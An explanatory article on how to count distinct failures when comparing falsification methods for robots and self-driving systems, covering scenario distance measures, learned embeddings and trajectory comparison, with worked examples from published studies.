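# Counting distinct failures when comparing robot falsification methods

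## What a failure count measures and when it misleads

Falsification tests an automated system, such as a self-driving car, a walking robot or a robot arm, by searching for situations in which it fails. Engineers usually run the search in a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time. Researchers have devised many search methods and often rank them by how many failures each one finds. This count is simple to compute, but its meaning depends on what the failures have in common, because ten collisions may expose ten different weaknesses in a car or the same weakness each time.

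### The parts of a test

In an invented example used throughout, a robot arm reaches for a mug on a shelf, between 0 and 30 cm from the left end. The *policy* is the controller under test, which turns observations such as camera images into actions such as motor commands. A *scenario* is one test situation, specified by its parameters. Here the only parameter is the mug's position. A *rollout* is one execution of the policy in one scenario. It produces a trajectory, which records how the arm and mug moved, and a verdict of pass or fail. A *failure* is a rollout that violates the stated requirement, for instance that the arm lifts the mug without tipping it. A *falsification method* is the procedure that chooses the scenarios, and its *budget* is the number of rollouts, or the amount of simulator time, that it may use.

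Published tests have the same parts but more parameters. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) test a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each scenario has four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. A rollout fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, and passes if neither happens within 500 time steps. A scenario for their simulated humanoid has 47 numbers.

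*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding an x for which f(x) ∉ ψ, where x is whatever the tester may vary, f is the simulated system, which turns x into a trajectory, and ψ is the requirement that the trajectory should satisfy. The survey treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. One failing x is enough under this definition of falsification. The definition doesn't specify what a second failure adds, so anyone who ranks methods by number of failures has to decide that.

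### How the methods search

A pass/fail result gives a search little guidance, since a near miss and a clear success both count as passes. Many methods therefore compute a graded score for each rollout, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, and look for scenarios that lower it.

Random sampling uses no such signal. It draws scenarios from a fixed distribution and runs them, which wastes most of the budget when failures are rare. However, it finds failures in proportion to how often that distribution produces them.

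Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, selects those with the lowest scores, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering them. A common variant, CMA-ES, samples scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the lowest-scoring ones.

Bayesian optimisation suits rollouts that take a lot of time or compute. It fits a *surrogate*, a learned model that is quick to run, to predict how a rollout will go, and chooses the next scenario based on the prediction and its uncertainty. The usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many parameters or many samples. The same method can choose trials for measuring a policy's general performance on a real robot, as in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026).

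A reinforcement-learning adversary is a second policy that learns, by trial and reward, to disturb the policy under test at each step, for example by adding noise to its sensors. Because it reacts to the current state, it can handle long rollouts, but its training can be brittle and require many rollouts.

Quality-diversity search sorts scenarios into grid cells by a description of what happens in them, keeps the most damaging scenario in each cell, and alters these to fill more cells. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies this method to walking robots, evolving terrains that make the controller fail in a range of ways.

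### Why failures bunch together

Failures also cluster in ordinary software. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes a faulty program by its failure rate (the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure) and its failure pattern (the shape and location of those inputs). Failing inputs may form a compact block, a narrow strip or scattered points, and blocks and strips are more common than scattered points.

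There is a physical reason to expect the same of robots. If the mug shifts by two millimetres, the camera image hardly changes, so the policy will usually issue almost the same commands and the arm will make almost the same mistake. But failures can scatter where a tiny change affects the outcome, such as whether a fingertip lands inside or outside the mug's handle.

Lin and colleagues mapped these shapes for reinforcement-learning policies on three simple control tasks (the cart and pole, a lunar lander, and a car that must build up speed to climb a hill). They trained three policies for each task with different algorithms, then ran up to 100,000 scenarios per policy, using a method that tries the hardest starts first and otherwise spreads out evenly. Block-shaped failures clustered where the task is hardest, across training algorithms. The maps also contained point-shaped failures scattered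 away from the hard areas. These scenarios have only two or four parameters. The humanoid's have 47, and trying just two values of each would take more than 100 trillion rollouts. Lin and colleagues therefore drew no such map for it, and it remains uncertain how far blocks dominate in realistic robot tests.

When failures occur in blocks, a search can get a high failure count by staying in one block. The cart-and-pole policy that Lin and colleagues used to compare methods failed in 226 of 100,000 random scenarios, so 1,000 random rollouts would find about two failures. Suppose an optimiser with the same budget of 1,000 rollouts needs 500 to reach its first failure, then tries small variations of it, half of which also fail. The remaining 500 rollouts would find about 250 more failures, all in the same block.

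Each type of guided search can return to the same failure for a different reason. Evolutionary search breeds new scenarios from the lowest-cost ones, a surrogate model predicts low cost near known failures and so steers the search back to them, and an adversary earns reward for repeating behavior that has already caused a failure. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods often settle on one failure, for example the likeliest or the worst, and leave the others unexplored.

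Quality-diversity search does not guarantee broad coverage of failures. The version that Lin and colleagues ran mutates a failure intensively once it has one. It found many failures in the cart-and-pole task but missed those near the edge of the range where the cart starts far to the left and at rest. Its grid spreads the search over kinds of behaviour, but varied behaviours can come from a narrow set of starting positions. Lin and colleagues judged that more rollouts would hardly help. The search also needed 1,617 rollouts on average to reach its first failure, against 492 for random sampling.

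The most lopsided count comes from a commercial self-driving truck. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 rollouts with random noise. A trained reinforcement-learning adversary made it crash in 94.6% of 300 rollouts (284 crashes). A diffusion model, which learns to generate noise sequences resembling the most dangerous ones so far, made it crash in 3.1% (nine crashes). But Warner and colleagues describe the adversary as prone to mode collapse, meaning that all its failures follow one similar pattern, and they rate the diffusion model's failures as likelier and more diverse. The likelihoods support the first claim, but nine crashes are weak evidence of diversity.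 When they clustered 300 of the adversary's failures, they found three groups. Whether the adversary found one pattern or three, it found far fewer distinct failures than its 284 crashes suggest.

A robot-arm comparison shows the same gap under an equal budget. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 3,200 rollouts against policies that turn images and a written instruction into arm movements. It counted scenarios in which the policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. CMA-ES, set to maximise the failure rate, broadly matched the paper's quality-diversity search on that count, but its scenarios clustered around a few configurations. On π0.5, the most robust of the three policies, the quality-diversity search also had the higher count. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to varied scenarios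 helping the search reach remote ones. Searching near known failures works well when the first block of failures is easy to find, but it can stall when that block is hard to find.

### Four ways to be the same failure

A *counting rule* is the full procedure that turns a list of failures into a number of distinct ones. The rule must determine which failures are *near-duplicates*, meaning those that differ from a failure already found only in ways that don't matter for the purpose of the count. Two failures can match at four levels, and each level suits a different purpose.

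| What the two failures share | In the mug example | Purpose it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario | The mug stands at exactly the same position | Estimating exposure |
| The region of scenarios | The two positions lie a few millimetres apart | Retraining the policy |
| The behaviour, or *failure mode* | The gripper clips the rim and tips the mug, wherever it stands | Comparing methods |
| The *root cause* | One repair ends both failures | Debugging |

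Exposure means how often the system will fail in use. Only the scenario itself matters here, and near-duplicates must stay in the count because a wide region of failures is more dangerous than a narrow one, since more rollouts land in it. The scenarios must also appear as often as they would in use, or the count needs a correction. Corso and colleagues give the standard correction, importance sampling, which weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the scenario in use and q(x) is its density under the search. A failure that the search made ten times more likely than it is in use counts as a tenth. The correction works only if the search could have reached every failing scenario and q(x) is known, which is seldom true of an optimiser that concentrates on one spot. Exact repeats need separate care because a search that starts from known failures may replay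 them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave such replays out in *DreamTest*.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes the other tasks, because it requires finding failures and makes the most likely one easy to identify. This holds for the tasks as Corso and colleagues define them, but a failure probability of 1% could come from one defect or from twenty.

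Retraining needs examples from many regions, because a policy learns little more from fifty copies of one situation than from one. Zhao and colleagues tested this by retraining each policy on its own successful rollouts from the scenarios each method had found, then measuring success on the original tasks and on held-out scenarios from all the methods. The weakest policy's average success fell from 52% to 46% with the clustered CMA-ES scenarios and rose to 56% with the quality-diversity scenarios. A second policy rose from 61% to 65% with the CMA-ES scenarios and to 79% with the quality-diversity ones. π0.5 ended at 79% and 81% respectively, too close to separate with four trials per held-out scenario. Variety helped most clearly where the two methods had found similar numbers of usable scenarios, so the count alone would not have predicted the benefit.

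Behaviour is the practical level for comparing methods, since anyone with the recorded rollouts can judge it without repairing anything. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testing should look for informative and varied faults instead of as many failures as possible, which could all be similar car crashes. Grouping failures by behaviour can greatly reduce the count. In the driving tests of *Dynasto* (2026), roughly 200 failures remained after duplicates were removed, and clustering reduced them to about 12 patterns for each driving system, including unsafe lane changes and failures to brake.

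Even at this level, the number of distinct failures depends on which part of the rollout the tester cares about. Mazouni and colleagues described each lunar landing by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. By that description, their quality-diversity search found 189% more kinds of failure than random sampling. Yet the final states of its failed landings were up to 30% less spread out than those of random sampling. They interpret this to mean that the craft touched down in many different places and then repeatedly struck the same edge of the terrain.

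Debugging requires finding the root cause, the defect whose repair would remove the failure. A team with 250 failures caused by one defect has one thing to fix. Root causes are the hardest level to observe, because only a repair can confirm them. The levels also do not nest neatly. Camera lag could make the arm tip the mug at one end of the shelf and miss it at the other, while two unrelated defects could cause identical spills at neighbouring positions.

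### Failures to remove before counting

We learn nothing about a policy from a failure that no policy could have avoided, such as failing to lift a mug that is glued to the shelf. Lin and colleagues call a scenario valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it. For the three tasks whose starting ranges they had altered, they supplied reference policies to show that every failure was solvable. Warner and colleagues counted a collision as unavoidable if preventing it required the truck to decelerate faster than its maximum of 7 m/s². Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were unavoidable by this test, which left five failures of the planner. They published this check only for the diffusion model, so the adversary's count has not been corrected in the same way.

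Without a filter, the crudest method can get the highest failure count. Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling scenarios uniformly over the whole permitted range. The policies failed consistently in these scenarios, which would have produced a high raw count. The weakest policy never succeeded in any of them.

Their filter, which drops any scenario where the policy under test fails every time, suits their aim of collecting successes to learn from, but it is too strict as a general rule for counting failures. A policy that behaves identically on each run either always passes or always fails in a given scenario, so the filter would discard all of its failures. Checking whether other policies can succeed is safer. *RoboRecover* (2026) runs 20 trials of each candidate scenario, five with each of four reference policies, and keeps the scenario if between 2 and 18 succeed. This still discards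 solvable scenarios that current policies can't handle, which may be the ones a tester most wants to see.

The simulator can also cause a failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated tasks in which a robot puts an object into a container. In one rollout the robot set a can down correctly inside a basket, but in a single physics step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out. The physics engine had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall and pushed them apart. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained an event of this kind. The policy failed the can-and-basket task 23 times, and 18 of those rollouts passed when Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions with a limit on how fast the engine could push objects apart.

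These false failures cluster as real ones do, in this case around thin walls. An optimiser that found such a cluster would be rewarded for continuing to sample there, and its failure count would rise because of a software error in the simulator.

### Eight failures against four

In the invented mug example, suppose two methods test the same policy with 30 rollouts each. Method A is an optimiser and Method B samples positions at random. Every position on the shelf is within the arm's reach and the simulator works correctly, so all the failures are valid.

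| Method | Mug positions at which the policy failed (cm) | Raw count |
|---|---|---|
| A (optimiser) | 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 12.0, 12.2 | 8 |
| B (random) | 4.4, 12.1, 20.0, 26.0 | 4 |

A found eight failures in 30 tests and B found four, but only B's result directly estimates how often the robot would fail in use. If the mug is equally likely to stand anywhere on the shelf, B's four failures suggest a failure rate of about 13%, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 30%. A's count doesn't estimate that rate, since A chose where to look and six of its eight failures lie within a single centimetre.

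Comparing falsification methods by the number of distinct failures they find requires first deciding whether failures with a mug at 4.0 cm and at 4.2 cm count as one or two. That decision requires a way to measure how far apart two scenarios are.

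## Measuring how alike two test scenes are

When scenarios have only one parameter, such as a mug's position, subtraction is enough to compare them. Positions of 4.0 cm and 4.2 cm are 2 mm apart. Most scenarios have many parameters in different units, so a tester needs a *scenario distance*, a single number that combines all the differences between two scenarios. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff et al., 2026) defines this loosely. The distance must measure dissimilarity over a chosen set of features and equal zero when those features are identical. It need not satisfy the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Without it, A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are very far apart, which complicates grouping failures.

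The simplest distances compare only the set-ups and ignore what happened afterwards.

### Exact match after rounding

The weakest rule rounds every parameter and treats two failures as the same if all the rounded values match. In the mug example, the optimiser's failures at 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 12.0 and 12.2 cm count as eight distinct failures if the tester rounds to the millimetre. Rounding to whole centimetres reduces them to three, at 4, 5 and 12 cm. But this separates 4.4 from 4.6 and merges 4.6 with 5.0, although 4.6 and 5.0 are twice as far apart.

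The rounding rule misses more near-duplicates as the number of parameters grows. Suppose two near-duplicates have a 90% chance of rounding to the same value on any one parameter, independently of the others. With 25 parameters, they match on all of them only 7% of the time (0.9²⁵), so the rule removes exact replays but misses about 93% of near-duplicates.

### From parameters to one number

A better rule first divides each difference by the width of that parameter's range, so that centimetres and friction coefficients become comparable. For numeric parameters, the normalised Euclidean distance between scenarios x and y is

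d(x, y) = √[ (1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − yᵢ) / (uᵢ − lᵢ))² ]

where n is the number of parameters and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values that parameter i may take. The result lies between 0 and 1. The ranges should come from the test specification and be the same for every method. If a tester scaled by the spread of each method's own failures, a tight cluster would stretch until it seemed as varied as a broad one.

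An alternative is to use only the largest difference on any single parameter. Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, do this for benchmarks such as a simulated automatic transmission. They scale every input to between −1 and 1, and with a similarity threshold of 0.95 they describe two tests as similar if no input differs by more than 5%. Their printed formula, 1 − 2 max|xᵢ − yᵢ|, doesn't fit that description. Inputs can differ by up to 2, so the formula can fall to −3, though they define similarity as running from 0 to 1. Halving the largest difference instead of doubling it fits both statements. At the same threshold, the printed formula requires matches four times as close as the halved version does.

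Not every parameter is a plain number, and each kind needs its own rule:

- **Categories**, such as the mug's colour, have no natural spacing. The usual difference is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't.
- **Angles** wrap around. Directions of 350° and 10° are 20° apart, so the tester takes the shorter way round and divides by 180°. A mug without a handle looks the same from every side, and its rotation should be left out.
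- **Varying numbers of objects** need matching first. If two scenes contain the same two bottles listed in a different order, comparing the first with the first gives a large and meaningless distance. The remedy is to pair objects of the same type so that the total distance is as small as possible, then add a fixed penalty for each unpaired object.
- **Inactive parameters** exist only under some condition, as a bottle's position does only if there is a bottle.

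Hutter and Osborne developed the usual treatment of inactive parameters in *A Kernel for Hierarchical Parameter Spaces* (2013), for surrogate models like those used in Bayesian optimisation. As *A First Analysis of Kernels for Kriging-based Optimization in Hierarchical Search Spaces* (2018) restates it, the difference between two scenarios in a parameter is zero if the parameter is inactive in both, depends on its two values if it is active in both, and is a constant if it is active in only one, because there is then no second value to compare. *Energy-aware frugal Bayesian optimization* (2026) still uses these three cases.

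Gower's distance then combines the per-parameter differences dᵢ, each between 0 and 1, as a weighted average:

D(x, y) = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights wᵢ are usually all 1. The example below adds five parameters to the mug scene and uses a constant of 1 for any parameter that is active in only one scene.

| Parameter | Range | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug position | 0–30 cm | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.05 |
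| Shelf friction | 0.2–1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Handle direction | 0–360° | 350° | 10° | 0.11 |
| Mug colour | white, red, blue | white | white | 0 |
| Second object | none, bottle | none | bottle | 1 |
| Bottle position | 0–30 cm | inactive | 22 | 1 |

The differences add up to 2.41, so D is 0.40. The normalised Euclidean distance over mug position and friction alone would be 0.18.

Most of the 0.40 comes from the bottle, which the formula counts twice, once as the second object and once through its position. Hutter and Osborne point out the same double penalty in their own method. Their formula has a setting that controls how much a difference in activity counts relative to a difference in value. In the mug scene, D falls to 0.28 if the formula leaves out the bottle's position whenever only one scene has a bottle.

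### Parameters that do not matter

The bottle is harder to deal with because it stands at 22 cm, well away from a mug at 5.5 cm, and may have nothing to do with the failure. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes the same problem in driving. If a car hits a pedestrian standing in front of it, a tester can generate many "different" failures by moving a second pedestrian who is far from the crash. An earlier rule would accept them all because it counted two scenarios as distinct if a single variable differed enough.

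AutoFuzz, the search tool in that paper, uses a stricter rule. Two violations of the same type are distinct only if at least a set percentage of all the adjustable fields differ. Discrete fields differ if their values are not identical, and continuous fields differ if the gap between their values is at least a set percentage of the range. If the required gap is 15%, speeds of 3 and 4 m/s in a range of 0 to 10 count as the same. By default, at least 10% of the fields must differ, which means three fields in a scenario with 26, and the required gap for continuous fields is half the range. This rule prevents the simplest way of inflating the count, but the three differing fields could still be the distant pedestrian's two position coordinates and walking speed.

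An averaged distance has the same weakness. Suppose that only the mug's position affects the outcome, and that it differs by 1% of its range in one pair of failures, the near-duplicates, and by 50% in another. The scenes also have irrelevant parameters, such as lighting and wall colour, each drawn at random from its full range. The table gives the root of the mean squared Euclidean distance, without division by n.

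| Irrelevant parameters | Near-duplicate pair | Different pair | How often the near-duplicates measure farther apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | never |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 34% |
| 24 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 43% |

With 24 irrelevant parameters, the distance ranks the pairs little better than chance. Dividing by n doesn't help, because it shrinks both distances by the same factor.

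The error also favours some search methods over others. Random sampling redraws every irrelevant parameter for each rollout, so repeats of the same failure measure as far apart and can be counted as distinct. An optimiser that keeps the wall colour fixed while it adjusts the mug doesn't get this advantage, even if both methods have found the same failure equally often.

Weighting each parameter by its influence on the outcome reduces the problem. With a weight of 1 on the squared difference in the mug's position and 0.01 on the squared difference in each of the 24 irrelevant parameters, the typical distances become 0.20 for the near-duplicates and 0.54 for the different pair. The near-duplicates are then always closer together than the different pair, because the irrelevant parameters add at most 0.24 to a squared distance, while the mug's position alone adds 0.25 to the different pair's.

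A tester can estimate the weights by changing one parameter at a time and recording the change in a graded score, such as the gripper's clearance from the rim. The tester can also fit a surrogate with a separate weight for each parameter. *A First Analysis of Kernels* sets such weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. For categories, *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions* replaces the 0-or-1 rule with a measure that puts two values close together when they tend to occur with the same outcomes. White and red mugs would then be close together if the policy fails equally often with both.

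Weights are specific to one policy, and the tester has to estimate them from rollouts that cover the range and include passes, since failures alone can't show what separates failing from passing. A weight based on pass or fail would also remove a parameter that changes the kind of failure but not how often the policy fails. For example, the handle's direction may decide whether the gripper clips the rim or knocks the handle without affecting the failure rate.

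### Comparing road shapes

Tests of lane-keeping software vary the road, which is a curve with no obvious list of parameters. To compare two roads, Peltomäki and Porres start both at the same point, heading the same way, and add up the distances between corresponding control points, the points through which the simulator draws the road. This is quick to compute, but an early bend displaces everything after it, so two roads that differ only in their first curve can be far apart by this measure.

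Other distances handle that case better. One records each road as a sequence of turning angles and counts the fewest edits needed to convert one sequence into the other (the Levenshtein distance), so changing one bend counts as one edit. The Jaccard distance cuts roads into segments and measures the share of segments that the two roads don't have in common. Dynamic time warping and the Fréchet distance align two curves before measuring the gap between them, and are also used to compare driven paths.

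All of this matters only if roads of different shapes make a car drive in different ways, which many testers had assumed without checking. Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2022) published a plan for testing that assumption, before they had results, in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* The plan covered 47 measures of how varied a set of roads is. Of these, 45 came from combining nine pairwise distances with five ways of merging many distances into one number, and the other two worked on the whole set directly. The data were more than 97,000 roads from a tool competition, with simulations of two driving agents. BeamNG.AI plans its path from perfect knowledge of the road, while Dave2, a neural network, steers from camera images.

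Klikovits and colleagues planned to draw random sets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 roads and correlate the variety of the roads with the variety of the driving. They described the driving on each road by the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane. The distance between two drives is the normalised Euclidean distance over these 20 numbers.

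They also planned to rotate roads into alignment, so that a straight road heading north would count as the same as one heading east. For Dave2, they planned the analysis both with and without rotation, because the sun's position and the car's own shadow affect how it steers. Whether two roads count as the same can therefore depend on the policy being tested.

Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues published the results under the same title in June 2026, extending the list to 53 measures. They found a strong correlation between variety of roads and variety of driving. The best measure, Feature Map, had a correlation of 0.95 and took very little computing time. According to the 2022 plan, feature maps place each road in a grid by properties such as smoothness and complexity, and treat roads in the same cell as similar. The correlations held for sets with roads of varying lengths, so testers don't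 need to correct for length.

This correlation is good evidence that varied roads are worth generating, but weaker evidence for counting failures. It was measured on whole sets of roads, so it doesn't establish that two similar roads produce the same failure. The sets were also drawn at random from all the roads, whereas a comparison of falsification methods concerns only the failing roads, which may be similar to each other.

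Summing all the pairwise distances was among the most effective ways of merging them in the 2026 results, but it is risky for counting distinct failures because a method could raise its score by repeating a scene. The 2022 plan lists the sum as insensitive to duplicates, but adding a copy of road A to a set that holds A and B doubles a plain sum.

Later work on roads also compares how the car drove. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (SANER 2026) cuts roads into sections, compares them using dynamic time warping and features of the car's driving, and clusters the results to drop roads that are redundant in both shape and behaviour. This requires a rollout on every road, so it suits pruning an existing collection better than choosing new tests.

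### Distances learned from data

Where a scene has no convenient parameters, a neural network can turn it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar scenes. The distance between two scenes is then the distance between their embeddings. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) does this for traffic scenes with varying numbers and types of road users. It represents each scene as a graph, trains a network on the graphs, and finds that clusters of the embeddings correspond to recognisable manoeuvres. This avoids matching objects by hand.

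Similar scenes can still get dissimilar embeddings, though. *Driving-RAG* (2025) compared embedding distances with explicitly calculated scenario distances. The two agreed only when training had pushed them to, and they agreed best with embeddings of 64 or 128 numbers. Without that training, the embedding distances deviated significantly. A tester who takes an embedding from a network trained for another purpose should therefore check it against some pairs of scenes whose similarity is already clear.

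Such checks are often informal. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a closed-loop driving challenge, uses embedding distance to pick new driving clips, because rule-based classes such as "straight driving" don't distinguish between clips in the same class. To validate the distance, it compares one scene with its nearest neighbour, a random scene and a distant one. The nearest scenes had similar road layouts, traffic density and curvature of the car's path. That rules out a useless embedding, but it doesn't show how reliably the distance separates near-duplicates from scenes that are merely alike, and a count of distinct failures depends on that separation.

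### Judging sameness by the policy's own activations

An embedding can also come from the driving or robot policy itself. *RealDrive* (2025) does something similar by taking its embedding from a planning model, on the grounds that earlier embeddings captured how road users interact but left out what matters for the car's own decisions.

Zhao and colleagues use the tested policy itself to compare scenes in their quality-diversity search, Q-DEG. The policy is a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. Each scenario has 25 parameters, which set the object positions, the camera position and orientation, the position of the light, and the colours of the table background and of reflections. Q-DEG measures variety with the policy's activations, its internal numeric signals, instead of these parameters. It runs the policy four times in each scenario, records the activations of the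 last layer before the action output at the start of each rollout, and averages them into one list. Zhao and colleagues call this list the policy's "first impression" of the scene.

The lists of activations range from 1,024 numbers for π0.5 to 4,096 for OpenVLA-OFT, and a grid with that many dimensions is impossible to fill. For each task, Zhao and colleagues therefore sampled 32 scenarios near the default set-up and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the activations varied most. They divided the resulting plane into 100 × 100 cells. Scenarios in the same cell count as alike, so near-copies can't inflate the search's objective.

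The main advantage of comparing scenes by their embeddings is that the tester doesn't have to set weights, such as how many centimetres of bowl position equal a change of table colour. A parameter that the network has learned to ignore will barely change the embedding. Variety in what the policy responds to is also close to what the tester wants for retraining.

Measuring distance between the policy's activations has larger drawbacks when the purpose is counting failures, partly because the distance inherits the policy's blind spots. If a network barely detects a dark bowl on a dark table, scenes with the bowl in quite different places may produce nearly the same activations and land in one cell. If a new table colour shifts the activations without changing how the arm fails, one failure fills several cells. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research on activations to support their choice,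 and the gains from retraining support it indirectly, but neither shows that scenarios in one cell fail in the same way.

The two directions account for only about 50% of the variation in activations, so the grid leaves out the other half. The directions also come from scenarios near the default and may fit poorly once the search moves away from it. Zhao and colleagues list compressing the activations this way as a limitation, since it may discard information relevant to the task.

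The distance is also specific to one policy. Cells for π0.5 have no counterpart for OpenVLA-OFT, so a tester can't use them to check whether the two policies share a failure. Retraining also changes the activations, so to check whether a repair removed a failure, the tester would have to keep a frozen copy of the original policy and use it to measure the scenarios from before and after the repair.

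A method has an advantage when it is scored with the same distance it uses in its own search. AutoFuzz and one rival discard candidates that resemble earlier violations, and in one junction scenario 100% of their violations were unique under the same rule. The three methods without that filter reached 42%, 22% and 10%. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring variety with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, to compare pictures of each scene's first moment. Q-DEG still scored as more varied than the other methods for all three policies, which is more convincing than a high score on its own grid.

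Images of the first moment leave out what happens later, as do activations at the start of a rollout and the parameters themselves. AutoFuzz's tests include a car turning right behind a slowing vehicle that hides a pedestrian. When the vehicle ahead drove at 3 m/s, the car detected the pedestrian too late and hit them. At 4 m/s, it had an earlier view and braked in time. At 2 m/s, it detected the pedestrian late but was moving slowly enough to stop. The three scenes are almost identical at the start, and only their trajectories show that they unfold differently.

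## Measuring how alike two failed trajectories are

Many studies compare the trajectories of failed rollouts instead of the set-ups, because scenes as similar as AutoFuzz's three right turns can have different outcomes and very different scenes can lead to the same failure. The tester first chooses a *representation*, meaning which parts of a trajectory to keep and in what form. Every representation removes some differences between failures and exaggerates others. The tester then chooses how to measure the distance between two representations.

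### Why set-ups and outcomes diverge

Two scenes can match exactly and still unfold differently, because the description of a scene seldom includes everything that affects the outcome. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tested a drone's obstacle avoidance, shifting and rotating every flight path into one standard position so that obstacles in the same places relative to the path made the same scene. They trained a surrogate on simulations of a single straight flight and reused it for other routes, but its predictions didn't transfer well to different kinds of routes. They note that the drone's response can also depend on its speed, its heading, the state of its controller and the earlier parts of the flight.

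Some simulators give different results for identical scenes. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, ran each of their humanoid and driving scenarios ten times and counted a scenario as a failure if more than half of the runs failed. One scenario can then produce up to ten failed trajectories, and the tester has to choose which of them to compare. The repeated runs also help calibrate the distance measure. If two runs of the same scenario are typically 0.5 apart, a distance of 0.4 between two scenarios is no evidence that they fail differently.

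The same study also gives examples of different scenes failing alike. Its tool, INDAGO, uses a surrogate to search for scenarios in which a learned policy fails. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failing scenarios by set-up and, separately, by trajectory. They scored how evenly each search method's failures covered the groups, from 0% (all in one group) to 100% (the same number in each). On the driving task, the version of INDAGO that found the most failures scored 98% for set-ups but only 13% for trajectories, so very different tracks led to similar drives. On the parking task, the same version scored 2% for set-ups and 29% for trajectories. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, ran INDAGO 50 times on the parking task and got median scores of 0% for set-ups and 49% for trajectories. Set-up and trajectory scores are only roughly comparable, because the two groupings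 can have different numbers of groups, but variety in one was a poor guide to variety in the other.

*A novel failure indexing approach with run-time values of program variables* (2023) states that, for ordinary software, the distance between two failures should be as small as possible when the same fault triggered them, but not when different faults did. A tester who doesn't yet know the faults can't measure this directly, but can work out in advance which differences between failures a representation will discard.

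### The whole trajectory at a common length

The simplest representation is a single list of one or two signals recorded at every step. In *DreamTest*, Xu and colleagues record the car's two-dimensional position for a parking task, the height of the torso for a humanoid, and the cross-track error (the car's sideways distance from the centre of the road) for a driving task.

Failures end at different times, so the lists have different lengths, but a distance that subtracts them step by step needs lists of equal length. Xu and colleagues, like Biagiola and Tonella before them, add zeros to the end of each shorter list to match the longest.

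The zeros can dominate the distance. Suppose a humanoid's torso is 1.4 m high when it stands, and two rollouts end in identical falls, one of them 50 steps later. For about 50 steps the distance compares a height of 1.4 m with a zero, which adds roughly 50 × 1.4² = 98 to the squared distance. Two falls that end at the same step but differ in height by 30 cm over the last 20 steps add only 20 × 0.3² = 1.8. In this example, the difference in timing therefore adds more than fifty times as much to the squared distance as the difference in how the humanoid fell.

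The size of the effect depends on what zero means for the signal. A cross-track error of zero means that the car is on the centre line, so a car that left the road early appears to have returned to the line and stayed there. Padding then adds little to the distance, provided that the other car stayed near the centre until its own failure. For a position, zero is the origin of the coordinates. Bartlett and colleagues give a parking scenario in which the car starts at (1.83, −4.96), so padding would put a crashed car about five metres from its start.

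A trajectory's length can be informative. A parking rollout fails if the car collides or doesn't park in time, and padding helps to separate collisions from time-outs, but it separates early collisions from late ones just as strongly. Bartlett and colleagues also compress the padded lists with principal component analysis before grouping them. For a signal such as height, length would account for much of the variation that the compression keeps.

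The main alternative to padding the shorter list is stretching it. In *Time series classification for varying length series*, Tan, Petitjean and colleagues (2019) illustrate the choice using words as examples. Matching "bat" with "batman" requires cutting the longer word, while matching "bat" with "bbaatt" requires stretching the shorter one. They show the same distinction with six recorded series from three classes. Rescaling recovered the classes when the series differed in length because of their sampling rates, but padding split one class. When the series differed in where they ended, padding recovered the classes and rescaling split one.

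Failed rollouts can differ in length because a policy may move more slowly or a crash may end a rollout early. Cutting the end of the longer list, which suits "batman", would be a mistake here because the end contains the crash. To get equal lengths without stretching, it is better to line up the final steps and drop the surplus from the beginning.

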